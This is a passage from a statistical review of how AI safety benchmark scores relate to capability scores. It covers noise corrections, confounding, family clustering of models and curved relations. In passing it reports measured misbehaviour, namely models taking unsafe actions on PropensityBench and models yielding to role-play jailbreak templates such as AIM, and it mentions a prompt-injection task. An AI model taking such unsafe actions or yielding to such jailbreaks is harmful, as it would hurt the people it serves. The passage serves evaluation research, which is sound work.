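| 500 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 12% |

Li and Ni's real data consist of training images, but the mathematics depends on the number of units and measurements, whatever the units are. The first two rows therefore apply to panels of 20 and 50 models if the models are independent and their scores equally noisy. With 20 models and three runs each, the estimated reliability must exceed about 0.38 to pass the test, and the rule never multiplies a correlation by more than 1.56. The gains with 500 units do not apply to panels of this size.

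In the original panel of Wang and colleagues, capability and misalignment safety correlated at −0.44. With a reliability of 0.96 for capability, Spearman's formula corrects this to −0.54 if the misalignment test's reliability is 0.70. But that reliability is uncertain. If the test's two scenarios count as repeated measurements, the method behind Li and Ni's confidence bounds gives a 95% interval of about 0.29 to 0.87 for it. Over that interval, the corrected correlation ranges from −0.48 to −0.83. Li and Ni's rule gives about −0.49.

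None of these corrections strengthens the evidence for a relation. The bootstrap interval around −0.44 already included zero, and dividing both ends by the same factor leaves zero inside it. The other safety tests have reliabilities of 0.96 or more, so Spearman's formula is safe to use on them but changes the correlation by only a few percent.

Two other methods correct the slope. Deming regression fits a line while allowing for errors in both scores, but analysts must supply the ratio of the two error variances. Its basic form assumes that every model would lie exactly on the line without noise. Equally capable models can differ in safety because their developers trained them differently, so an analyst who bases the ratio on measurement noise alone would get too steep a line.

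SIMEX, short for simulation and extrapolation, adds extra noise to the capability scores in several known amounts, records how much the slope shrinks each time, and extends the trend back to zero noise. Analysts need to know how much noise the scores already had and choose a curve for the extrapolation. In their standard forms, both methods treat the errors in the two scores as independent, so neither can remove bias from a shared prompt or judge.

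## What remains after adjusting for a noisy capability score

Noise in a capability score weakens its correlation with safety scores. It can also leave two other scores correlated after researchers adjust for capability, even if capability is the only link between them. This happens because subtracting what the noisy score predicts removes only part of capability's influence. Epidemiologists call this residual confounding.

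### How noise leaves part of capability behind

The partial correlation between a safety score S and an outcome Y, adjusted for a capability score X, is

r_SY·X = (r_SY − r_SX × r_YX) / √((1 − r_SX²)(1 − r_YX²))

Suppose that S and Y each correlate at 0.8 with true capability and have no other link. They then correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and adjusting for true capability brings this to zero. If the capability score has a reliability of only 0.8, its correlations with S and Y shrink to 0.8 × √0.8 ≈ 0.716, but the correlation between S and Y stays at 0.64:

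r_SY·X = (0.64 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) = 0.128 / 0.488 ≈ 0.26

The table repeats the calculation for other reliabilities. Each p-value is calculated as if the observed correlation equaled the expected one.

| Reliability of the capability score | Adjusted correlation (should be 0) | p with 26 models | p with 200 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.0002 |
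| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.09 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.02 | below 0.0001 |

With 26 models, an adjusted correlation of 0.26 has an interval from −0.15 to 0.60, so most researchers would report no significant correlation. With 200 models, the interval is much narrower but still centered on 0.26 rather than zero, so the chance of a false positive rises from about 24% to about 96%.

The reliabilities of 0.96 for MMLU and 0.97 for GPQA only account for noise from the choice of questions, so the problem may be larger than they suggest. The adjustment depends on how closely the capability score tracks whatever ability affects both S and Y. If that ability is skill with software tools, and exam results correlate with it at 0.9, the exams' effective reliability for the adjustment is 0.9² = 0.81.

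Noise in the capability score leaves a large correlation after adjustment only when capability is strongly related to both of the other scores, and that correlation can be negative. *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* shows in simulations that noise in a confounder can bias an estimate toward zero or away from it, depending on the signs of the relationships. In Wang and colleagues' original panel, capability correlated at +0.60 with task success and at −0.44 with misalignment safety. If those two outcomes had no other link and the capability score had a reliability of 0.8, they would still correlate at about −0.09 after adjustment, which is too small to matter in a panel of about 20 models.

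### False positives in simulations and personality data

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In 120 simulated days, sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Adjusting for recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a highly significant correlation of 0.33. When Westfall and Yarkoni repeated the simulation 10,000 times, ice cream sales appeared to predict deaths independently of temperature in 92% of runs.

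They then calculated how often a test at the 5% level would wrongly find a separate link in more typical studies. In these studies, the predictor and the control variable are equally noisy. The correlation column gives the control's true correlation with both the predictor and the outcome.

| Observations | Correlation | False positives, reliability 0.8 | False positives, reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
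| 30 | 0.6 | 7% | 12% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 9% | 19% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 16% | 48% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 25% | 76% |

The first row is closest to a model panel. Its error rates are only modestly too high because small panels have little power to detect any effect.

A related mistake is to conclude that two measures capture different things because each predicts an outcome after adjusting for the other. Two noisy measures of the same thing will also do this, since each supplies information that the other's noise obscures. Westfall and Yarkoni put the false-positive rate above 65% with 300 observations, reliabilities of 0.8 and a true correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. The same could happen with two safety benchmarks that measure the same tendency to refuse.

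Westfall and Yarkoni's remedy is a structural equation model, which treats the true scores as unobserved variables and includes the measurement noise in the equations. If there is only one score per trait, the analyst has to assume a reliability R and set the noise variance to (1 − R) times the score's variance. They recommend trying a range of reliabilities to see where the conclusion changes.

They tested the remedy on 604 adults who had taken two personality questionnaires and reported how often they did various things, grouped into 60 kinds of behavior. Both questionnaires measure extraversion, conscientiousness and openness, and psychologists regard the two versions of each as essentially the same trait. Ordinary regression nevertheless found many behaviors that the two versions seemed to predict independently of each other, while the structural equation model found almost none. For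 agreeableness, the two versions independently predicted drug use only if both reliabilities were at least 0.92, but the estimates were 0.73 and 0.79.

Correcting for noise in the capability score takes far more data than a few dozen models provide. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated the sample size needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true adjusted correlation of 0.3 when confounding is strong. They needed about 80 observations if the control was measured perfectly, 180 if its reliability was 0.8, and 1,200 if its reliability was 0.4.

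In the example with two correlations of 0.8, a large-sample approximation gives the corrected estimate a standard error of about 0.3 for 26 models, compared with 0.2 for the uncorrected one. The correction removes a bias of 0.26 but adds enough noise that the typical total error is about 0.3 either way. With 200 models, it would cut that error from 0.27 to 0.11. For 26 models, the most useful part of the remedy is therefore trying a range of assumed reliabilities, which at least shows whether a finding holds only if the capability score is implausibly accurate.

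### Common causes outside the capability score

Even a perfect capability score would not remove the influence of other common causes. The forum objection to *Safetywashing* was that later models tend to have both more capability and more safety training, which would make release date a common cause. Suppose capability has no effect on safety, but release date correlates at 0.7 with capability and at 0.6 with each of two safety scores because developers improved their safety training over time. Each safety score would still correlate at 0.42 with capability. The two safety scores would correlate at 0.36 with each other, and adjusting for capability would only lower this to 0.22.

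A correlation of 0.7 between release date and capability is realistic. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed the scores of 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, on twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Release date explained about half the variance in the main factor behind the scores (R² = 0.505), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7.

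Zhu points out that scores would rise together whether they reflected one underlying capability or several that improve together. To separate these explanations, he subtracted the linear trend in release date from every benchmark and re-estimated the main factor. In a three-factor model, that factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. But the interval for this 14.9-point drop ran from −5.3 to +32.7, so even with 96 configurations, Zhu could not establish that the date trend contributed to the factor's dominance.

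In a further test, the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own under the rule Zhu set in advance. In another, however, three factors taken from the other benchmarks predicted each economic score somewhat better than a plain average did, lowering the typical error from 0.474 to 0.433 standard deviations. This advantage held for linear prediction methods but reversed for methods based on decision trees. The study includes no safety benchmarks, but it gives a reason to doubt that one capability score captures everything capability contributes to a safety score.

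Safety scores also correlate with release date. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that newer models committed fewer safety violations, with a correlation of −0.612 across 72 models. The decline was steady for Claude and GPT models but weaker or irregular for Gemini and Qwen. Among open-weight models, larger size and later release each predicted fewer violations after adjusting for the other, and model family explained almost none of the remaining variation.

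That last result doesn't cover Claude or GPT, and other tests have found large differences between developers. *PropensityBench* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the most likely to take unsafe actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet was much less likely to take them than most models with higher capability ratings. Wang and colleagues compared seven developers with at least three models each. After adjusting for capability, they found that the developer accounted for 34% of the variation in misalignment safety ranks and 57% in jailbreak safety ranks. Some of this variation could be due to chance, to abilities that MMLU and GPQA miss, or to how much effort each developer puts into safety, which nobody has measured directly.

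Adjusting for capability can even create a correlation. Model size and the quality of post-training (the training after a model first learns to predict text) both raise capability. If the two are unrelated and each correlates at 0.5 with capability, they correlate at −0.25/0.75 = −0.33 after adjusting for it, because a small model needs better post-training to be as capable as a large one. A safety score that depends on size would then appear to conflict with one that depends on post-training.

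### Adjusted scores for individual models

A capability-adjusted score for one model contains the error in the fitted line as well as the error in the model's own safety score. If s is the typical scatter around the line, the line's standard error at capability C is

s × √( 1/n + (C − C̄)² / Σ(Cᵢ − C̄)² )

The second term grows with distance from the average, because a small error in the slope matters more further out. To predict the safety score of a new model, analysts must also allow for the scatter itself, which adds 1 under the root:

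prediction error = s × √( 1 + 1/n + (C − C̄)² / Σ(Cᵢ − C̄)² )

The capability scores of Ren and colleagues' 26 chat models average zero, and their squares add up to about 230. The table is based on an assumed scatter of 8 points on a 100-point safety test and an assumed standard error of 4 points for a single model's safety score. Wang and colleagues report 4 points as the median standard error for their misalignment test.

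| Capability of the new model | Standard error of the line | Margin for comparing it with the line | Margin for predicting its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 1.6 | ±9 | ±17 |
| −7.56 (equal to the weakest model) | 4.3 | ±12 | ±19 |
| 10 (about twice the strongest) | 5.5 | ±14 | ±20 |

An adjusted score of +10 would be good evidence that a model is safer than is typical for its ability if its capability is average, but not if it is at the edge of the capability range. Neither model would be unusual, since both would fall within the normal scatter. The last row also assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the data, which may be wrong.

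A model at the edge pulls the line toward its own score if it was used to fit the line. For the smallest Qwen1.5 model, the expression under the root in the first formula is 0.29. If that model scored 14 points above a line fitted to the other 25 models, its adjusted score from the line through all 26 would be 14 × (1 − 0.29) ≈ 10 points.

Noise in the capability scores biases the adjusted safety scores in favor of strong models whenever safety rises with capability. If safety truly rises by 4 points per unit of capability and the capability score has a reliability of 0.8, the fitted line rises by only 3.2 points per unit. The adjusted score of a model whose true capability is 5 units above average is then about 4 points too high on average, and that of a model 5 units below average is about 4 points too low. A developer of a strong model could present those 4 extra points as evidence of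 unusually good safety work.

### Testing the remedies on 26 models

Controlling for release date adds only one parameter, which barely widens the interval when comparing two safety scores. It reduces precision more when estimating how safety changes with capability. If date explains half the variance in capability, the variance of the estimated slope roughly doubles, unless date also explains much of the scatter in safety. Date is also only a rough measure of safety effort, so some of that effort's influence remains, just as some of capability's does. As Zhu notes, later models really are better, so the adjustment removes real improvement along with any other effect of time.

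Controlling for developer is harder with so few models. If each of the eight developers in Ren and colleagues' panel gets its own baseline, the slope depends only on differences between models from the same developer, so the single Databricks model contributes nothing to it. About 63% of the variation in capability lies within developers, but more than half of that comes from Alibaba's eight Qwen1.5 models, so the adjusted slope would largely describe one product line. Fixed baselines also wouldn't resolve the forum objection, because a developer's safety training can improve between releases.

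Instrumental variables, a method from economics, can remove noise without an assumed reliability. The analyst splits the capability questions into halves with scores X₁ and X₂ and estimates the slope for safety as

slope = cov(X₂, S) / cov(X₁, X₂)

Noise in one half is unrelated to noise in the other, so it cancels out of both covariances on average. *The association between polygenic scores for attention‐deficit/hyperactivity disorder and school performance*, which applies the method to genetic scores, lists three assumptions: the two measures must correlate, they must correlate only because of the underlying quantity, and their errors must be independent. Two halves of one exam can easily violate the last two assumptions because they share the exam's prompt format and omissions.

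The method also fails if the halves correlate weakly, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. A common rule of thumb is that the F statistic should be at least 10 when one half is used to predict the other. With 26 models, F is about 154 if the halves correlate at 0.93, as those of MMLU do, but less than 5 if they correlate at 0.4. Split halves therefore work well for a test like MMLU, where they would change the slope by only about 4% compared with using the full score, but work badly for a test noisy enough to need them. *Overcoming attenuation bias in regressions using polygenic indices* compares a version of this method with a reliability correction, and describes samples of fewer than 1,000 people as very small.

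Sensitivity bounds take a different approach, asking how strong an unmeasured common cause would have to be to explain a result. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes the robustness value, a measure by Cinelli and Hazlett. For an adjusted correlation r, with f² = r²/(1 − r²), it is

RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

A common cause that explained 43% of the remaining variance in both scores could reduce an adjusted correlation of r = 0.5 to zero. This percentage is called the robustness value. But with 26 models, a common cause that explained only 13% of the remaining variance in each score would be enough to make the result nonsignificant.

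*Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that such measures usually require a judgment about how large a bias is plausible, and gives an example that bases this judgment on an observed variable. Wang and colleagues found that developer differences accounted for 34% and 57% of the remaining variation in safety, so 13% looks easy to reach. Their adjusted correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm safety and resistance to jailbreaks has a robustness value of about 63%, and with 19 models, a common cause explaining about 38% of the variation in each score would make it nonsignificant. Noise in the exam scores probably doesn't explain the correlation, since capability correlated at only +0.08 with jailbreak safety. Differences in developers' safety training could explain much more of it, although both benchmarks are arguably meant to measure the tendency to refuse harmful requests that such training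 produces.

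## Why models from the same family count for less

The usual standard error of a correlation assumes that every model is an independent observation, but models from one company often share training data, methods and safety policies. If the company trains its models to be unusually cautious, most of them will score higher on safety than their capability predicts. Eight sizes of Qwen1.5 therefore provide less evidence about AI models in general than eight models from eight companies would.

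### How much precision a panel loses

The slope of a line fitted to predict safety from capability has an error proportional to Σxᵢeᵢ, where xᵢ is model i's capability minus the panel's average and eᵢ is the part of its safety score that capability doesn't explain. Among unrelated models, positive and negative products xᵢeᵢ tend to cancel, but two models with similar x and similar e have products of the same sign, so their errors add up.

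Economists call the resulting increase in variance the Moulton factor, after Brent Moulton:

variance factor = 1 + (m* − 1) × ρₓ × ρₑ

- m* is the sum of the squared family sizes divided by the number of models.
- ρₓ measures how alike family members are in capability.
- ρₑ measures how alike they are in what capability leaves unexplained.

Both ρₓ and ρₑ equal 1 if family members are identical and 0 if they are no more alike than unrelated models. The number of models divided by the variance factor is the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent models that would give the same precision. The variance factor is exact for the slope and approximate for the correlation.

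Grouping Ren and colleagues' 26 chat models by developer gives

m* = (8² + 5² + 3² + 3² + 2² + 2² + 2² + 1²) / 26 = 120/26 ≈ 4.6

With ρₓ = 0.3 and ρₑ = 0.6, the variance factor is 1 + 3.6 × 0.18 ≈ 1.65, which reduces the effective sample size from 26 to 26/1.65 ≈ 16. The interval around TruthfulQA's correlation of 0.81 widens from 0.58–0.92 to about 0.46–0.94. The interval around a correlation of zero widens from ±0.39 to ±0.50.

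The value of 0.6 for ρₑ is close to the share of variation in jailbreak safety that Wang and colleagues attributed to developers (57%), but well above the share for misalignment safety (34%). The value of 0.3 for ρₓ may be too high for the 26 chat models. About 63% of their variation in capability lies within developers, which leaves 37% between them, but some of that 37% would appear even if the models were grouped at random. Correcting for this gives a ρₓ of about 0.14. The table shows how much these values matter.

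| ρₓ | ρₑ | Variance factor | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.34 | 1.17 | 22 |
| 0.14 | 0.57 | 1.29 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.65 | 16 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

With only eight developers, nobody can estimate ρₓ or ρₑ precisely, so the effective sample size is itself uncertain.

The loss is small when each family covers a wide range of capability, because ρₓ is then close to zero, and it can even become a gain. Suppose every developer releases a small, a medium and a large model, and models of the same size are equally capable. The family averages are then identical, ρₓ is −0.5, and with ρₑ = 0.6 the variance factor is 1 + 2 × (−0.5) × 0.6 = 0.4. A cautious developer raises the safety scores of its small and large models equally, which does not change the slope of the fitted line. The gain depends on safety changing with capability at the same rate in every family.

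Adding models to an already large family may not help. With ρₓ = 0.3 and ρₑ = 0.6, a ninth Qwen1.5 model would lower the effective sample size from 15.8 to 15.6, because an ordinary correlation weights every model equally and the extra model would give that family even more influence on the result. A model from a new developer would raise the effective sample size to 16.6.

Averages usually lose more precision than correlations do, because their variance factor is 1 + (m* − 1)ρₑ, which leaves out ρₓ. In the same panel, with ρₑ = 0.6, the average safety score would be as precise as an average over about eight independent models. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this correction to test prompts written from shared templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between responses to related prompts, the factor is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts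 give about as much precision as 290 independent ones.

### Correlation within and between families

Families can also change what a correlation means. Suppose that three developers each release three models:

| Developer | Capability scores | Safety scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 45, 50 | 50, 45, 40 |
| B | 55, 60, 65 | 65, 60, 55 |
| C | 70, 75, 80 | 80, 75, 70 |

Each developer's more capable models are less safe, with a correlation of −1. The developers' average capability and safety scores rise together from 45 to 60 to 75, so the correlation between those averages is +1. Across all nine models, the correlation is +0.80. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation found in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

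The overall Pearson correlation is a weighted mixture of the other two:

r = r_between × √(B_X B_Y) + r_within × √((1 − B_X)(1 − B_Y))

B_X and B_Y are the shares of the variance in capability and safety that lie between families. Both are 0.9 in this example, so r = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the family averages were closer together and both shares were 0.5, the overall correlation would be zero, even though the correlations within and between families would still be −1 and +1. Two panels can therefore give different correlations just because one has more variation between families.

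Which correlation matters depends on the decision. A customer choosing between companies may care most about the correlation between developers, while a company deciding whether to release a larger version of its model needs to know the correlation within its own model family. If a safety benchmark mainly measured capability, larger models should usually score better within families too. In the example they score worse, so an overall correlation of +0.80 would be a poor reason to dismiss the benchmark as merely a test of capability.

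### What happens within real developers

Wang and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each of the six developers with at least four models in the enlarged panel. A positive correlation means a developer's more capable models tended to be safer.

| Developer | Models | Capability and misalignment safety | Capability and jailbreak safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
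| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Average, weighted by number of models | | −0.14 | +0.26 |

The averages are close to the correlations for the whole panel, −0.16 and +0.34, so combining the developers does not produce a reversal like the one in the example. But the average of −0.14 does not describe any of the six developers well.

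Each of these correlations is very weak evidence on its own. If capability and safety were unrelated, four models with no tied scores would give a correlation of at least 0.4, positive or negative, three quarters of the time. Even Mistral's perfect −1.00 and Qwen's −0.90 each have a p-value of one in twelve. Anthropic's +0.71, from five models, is possible only if four of them tie on safety, so it depends on a single model. None of the twelve correlations in the table is significant at the 5% level.

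The six developers' correlations are more informative together than separately. A rough chi-squared test of whether all six share one correlation gives p ≈ 0.035 for misalignment and p ≈ 0.24 for jailbreaks. The misalignment result is modest evidence that more capable models behave better on that test at some companies and worse at others. Some developers' models also cover a narrow range of capability, which makes their correlations harder to compare.

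The evidence that developers differ at equal capability is stronger. Three models with capability scores about 0.8 standard deviations above average had very different misalignment safety scores, with 0.99 for OpenAI's o3-mini, 0.70 for xAI's Grok 4.3 and 0.19 for DeepSeek-V3. Among all models more than 0.4 standard deviations above average in capability, misalignment safety ranged from 0.01 to 1.00 and jailbreak safety from 0.45 to 0.99. No single developer is responsible for the differences, because when each was left out in turn, the remaining developers still accounted for 27% to 39% of the capability-adjusted variation in misalignment safety and 41% to 69% in jailbreak safety.

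### One model tested in many languages

Results for one model in several languages are related, much like results for models from one family. In *XL-SafetyBench*, the correlation between MMLU accuracy and attack success across 100 model–language pairs shrank from −0.47 to −0.03 once the researchers subtracted each model's and each language's average. The same subtraction weakened accuracy's correlation with cultural sensitivity from +0.84 to +0.23. Cultural sensitivity is the share of relevant answers in which a model points out a local taboo hidden in an ordinary request, such as a plan to give chrysanthemums as a thank-you gift in France, where they signify death.

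Most of the original relationship between accuracy and cultural sensitivity therefore came from differences between models or between languages. When a model was more accurate in a language than its own average and the language's average would predict, it was only slightly more likely to notice the corresponding country's taboos.

The 100 pairs also provide much less evidence than 100 unrelated models would. A correlation of −0.47 is highly significant with 100 independent observations (p < 0.0001) but not significant with ten (p = 0.17). The +0.84 correlation would be significant in both cases.

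A few models can strongly affect such a comparison even when each counts once. Across the ten models' averages, attack success and cultural sensitivity had a correlation of −0.74, but among the seven models whose weights are not public, it was only −0.27. *XL-SafetyBench* attributes most of the stronger correlation to the three open-weight models, which include the two that were worst on both tests. But with seven models, an interval around −0.27 runs from about −0.85 to +0.61, so these results do not establish that the relation differs between open and closed models.

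### Evidence that related models fail alike

Studies of wrong answers provide more direct evidence that related models behave alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% for guessing.

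Family accounts for only part of this agreement. On the first leaderboard, a shared developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and a shared base architecture with 7.6 points more. On the second, a shared developer was associated with 2.2 points more. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and sharing a developer made no statistically significant difference to how closely their errors correlated.

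These additions matter more for a safety–capability correlation than the overall agreement does, because an error common to every model shifts all the scores equally and leaves the correlation unchanged, while an error common to one family moves that family relative to the others. But the studies don't measure ρₑ directly. Two models can choose the same wrong answers on an exam and still have very different safety scores, or make different mistakes and have the same safety score.

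Models from different companies can also be similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated connection. Accurate models also tended to share errors even when their developers and architectures differed, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar trend as capability rises. A panel of frontier models from ten companies may therefore contain fewer than ten independent observations.

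Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to measure how related models are from what they write. For 38 models from 20 providers, they collected repeated answers to 100 open-ended prompts. They then measured how much better two models' answers compressed together than separately, since shared patterns make the combined file smaller. To remove the effects of answer length and which characters the models used, they compared this result with the result for the same answers in scrambled order.

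Pairs of models whose writing patterns differed more shared fewer wrong answers on ten other benchmarks. The average correlation was −0.216 (interval −0.309 to −0.122) after adjusting for similarity of meaning and for capability. It weakened to −0.128 and −0.106 with two stronger measures of meaning. Each of the 38 models appears in 37 of the 703 pairs, so Tieman and Markou calculated the uncertainty on each benchmark by resampling models rather than pairs. The correlation is too weak to replace information about how developers built their models, but it could help identify related models with different names.

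In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) treat the base model as a common cause of benchmark scores. A strong base model can raise both the mathematics and the instruction-following scores of every model fine-tuned from it, even if training one skill doesn't improve the other. They collected results for more than 1,500 models on six capability benchmarks and controlled for the base model when estimating how skills affect each other.

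Jin and colleagues found three underlying factors in models built on four popular Llama and Qwen bases. General reasoning affected instruction following, which in turn affected advanced mathematics. When they added two smaller bases, the first factor changed into a trade-off between reasoning and instruction following, while the other two remained consistent. Even in a very large collection, some conclusions can depend on which families analysts include. The study has no safety benchmarks, but a shared base could create or hide a correlation between safety and capability in the same way.

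### How biologists and anthropologists handle relatives

Researchers who compare cultures or species have faced this problem for more than a century, and anthropologists call it Galton's problem. In 1888, the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented statistical links between customs in several hundred societies. Francis Galton asked how many of those societies had developed the customs independently, since some could have inherited them from a common ancestor or copied them from neighbors.

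One response is to choose a balanced sample with few close relatives. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) argues that this discards most of the data without achieving complete independence. Keeping one model per developer would reduce Ren and colleagues' panel from 26 models to eight. The interval around a correlation of zero would then be about ±0.71, compared with ±0.50 from keeping all 26 and accounting for their relatedness.

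In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein proposed a method that keeps every species in the analysis. Analysts start with two sister species, subtract one's trait values from the other's, and divide by the difference expected given how long ago the two separated. They repeat this for each fork in the family tree, using estimated values for the ancestors, so n species give n − 1 differences. If traits drift randomly along the branches, these differences are independent of one another, and analysts can correlate the differences in one trait with those in another.

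For two chat models with the same base, the subtraction would cancel what both inherited from it. But a random walk is a questionable description of AI development, because a company can change its safety training for all its models at once.

Linguists also distinguish correlations within language families from correlations between them. *Computational Typology* (2025) examines whether the position of affixes, such as prefixes and suffixes, is related to whether a language uses prepositions or postpositions. It found a positive correlation between families, but the results within families were inconclusive. AI researchers with only a few models from most developers can easily end up in a similar position, finding a correlation between developers without being able to tell whether it holds among models from the same developer.

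### What counts as a family

AI models can inherit from several sources, whereas a species usually has a single line of ancestors. In distillation, developers train one model on another's outputs. In 2025, for example, DeepSeek trained Llama and Qwen models on the answers of its own model R1, so each of those models inherited from two companies. Developers can also merge models by averaging their weights, which gives the merged model two or more parents. In both cases, a single family label leaves out part of the model's ancestry.

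Even without distillation or merging, the same models can fall into different families depending on how they are grouped. *XL-SafetyBench* tested two models from the Indonesian Sahabat-AI project, one built on Google's Gemma 2 and the other on Meta's Llama 3. They count as one family when grouped by developer but as two when grouped by base model. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) uses even narrower families, treating Llama 3 and its instruction-tuned version as separate ones.

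The effective sample size can depend on whether models are grouped by developer or by base model. Alibaba trained the different sizes of Qwen1.5 largely separately, so grouping strictly by base model would put almost all of Ren and colleagues' 26 chat models in their own families. The formula would then give an effective sample size of about 26, compared with 16 when grouping by developer. The smaller figure is more believable for most safety tests, because a company usually applies similar safety training to all sizes of a model. Grouping by base model makes more sense when many people have fine-tuned models from a few bases.

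Analysts can avoid fixed groups by giving every pair of models a relatedness value rᵢₖ between 0 and 1:

variance factor = 1 + Σᵢ≠ₖ xᵢ xₖ rᵢₖ / Σᵢ xᵢ²

If each pair of models has its own value for how closely the two are related, a merged model can be partly related to each parent. But 26 models form 325 pairs, and 26 safety scores are far too few to estimate that many values. The values would have to come from records of how developers built the models or from comparisons of the models' outputs.

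Linguists are also unsure exactly how the languages they compare are related. *Evolution and trade-off dynamics of functional load* (2021) correlated features of the sound systems of Australian languages while allowing for shared ancestry, and repeated the calculation over 1,000 likely family trees. AI researchers could recompute the uncertainty interval for a correlation with models grouped first by developer, then by base model, then by known distillation, and report how much it changes.

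## Curved relations, ceilings and floors

Accounting for model families gives a more realistic interval around a correlation, but the correlation can still be a poor summary if safety scores do not rise or fall steadily with capability.

### What Pearson and Spearman correlations can miss

Spearman's ρ copes with curves that keep rising or keep falling, unlike Pearson's r, but neither can describe a relation that changes direction.

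Suppose five models have capability scores of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and each model's safety score is the square of its capability score: 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. Pearson's r and Spearman's ρ are both zero, even though capability completely determines safety. Spearman's ρ is −1 across the three weakest models and +1 across the three strongest. Two researchers who compared different sets of models could therefore correctly report opposite correlations.

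Older language models produced curves of this kind. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on eleven tasks from a contest to find problems that larger models do worse on. On six, performance fell as model size increased, then rose again beyond a certain size. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that on three of these tasks the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. It also reports a prompt-injection task on which performance first improved with size and then got worse.

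A correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence that two scores are unrelated. The Pearson correlation of about 0.10 in *PropensityBench* rules out a strong straight-line relation among the models tested, but not a curved one. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) suggests, from a scatter plot of models, that hazardous biological knowledge and safety refusals may be independent. In a second plot, which uses overall capability, the most capable models often have lower safety scores. A plot can show a curve that a correlation coefficient misses, but with a few dozen models it is easy to see curves that are due only to chance.

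### How a straight-line adjustment misleads

Benchmark scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so they often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) describes such a curve relating the logarithm of training compute to models' error rates.

A straight line fitted to an S-shaped curve gives misleading capability-adjusted scores. Suppose that safety depends only on capability c, through the logistic curve

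safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−2c))

| Capability | Safety | Prediction from the line | Capability-adjusted safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | −0.04 | +0.06 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.23 | −0.11 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.77 | +0.11 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.04 | −0.06 |

The model at c = 1 appears 11 points safer than the fitted line predicts, and the one at c = −1 appears 11 points less safe, even though capability explains all the variation in safety scores. The Pearson correlation is 0.98, so a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the line is accurate enough to judge individual models.

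The same mistake can make two benchmarks look related after adjustment because, as with a noisy capability score, the adjustment doesn't remove all of capability's effect. If both benchmarks follow the curve in the table, their adjusted scores correlate at +1. If one test is easier and the other harder, with curves centered on c = −1 and c = 1, their adjusted scores correlate at −0.98, which a researcher could easily mistake for a trade-off between two kinds of safety. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each score would weaken the two correlations to about +0.38 and −0.59 in a large panel.

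The shape of the curve also depends on how researchers measure capability, which has no natural unit. Stretching the top of the capability scale can turn a straight line into a curve, or the reverse. The models stay in the same order, so the Spearman correlation doesn't change, but the Pearson correlation does.

### Ceilings, floors and ties

A test has a ceiling when many models get the best possible score, and a floor when many get the worst. Wang and colleagues first measured jailbreak resistance with a single role-play template called AIM. Eleven of the 22 models refused every request, so the test could not distinguish between those eleven. Averaging the scores from three templates left no model at the ceiling.

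The capability-adjusted correlation with AgentHarm safety was +0.50 with the single template and +0.72 with all three. Averaging may not be the main reason for the increase. On its own, AIM gave +0.44, while the other two templates gave +0.70 and +0.62, so either would have been a better choice than AIM.

Wang and colleagues found another ceiling in XSTest, which contains both harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them. Every model refused between 83% and 100% of the harmful prompts, with a standard deviation of only 4.5 points. Refusals of the harmless prompts varied more, from 0% to 60%, though all but two models refused 15% or fewer. This lack of variation could easily produce a weak correlation with either score.

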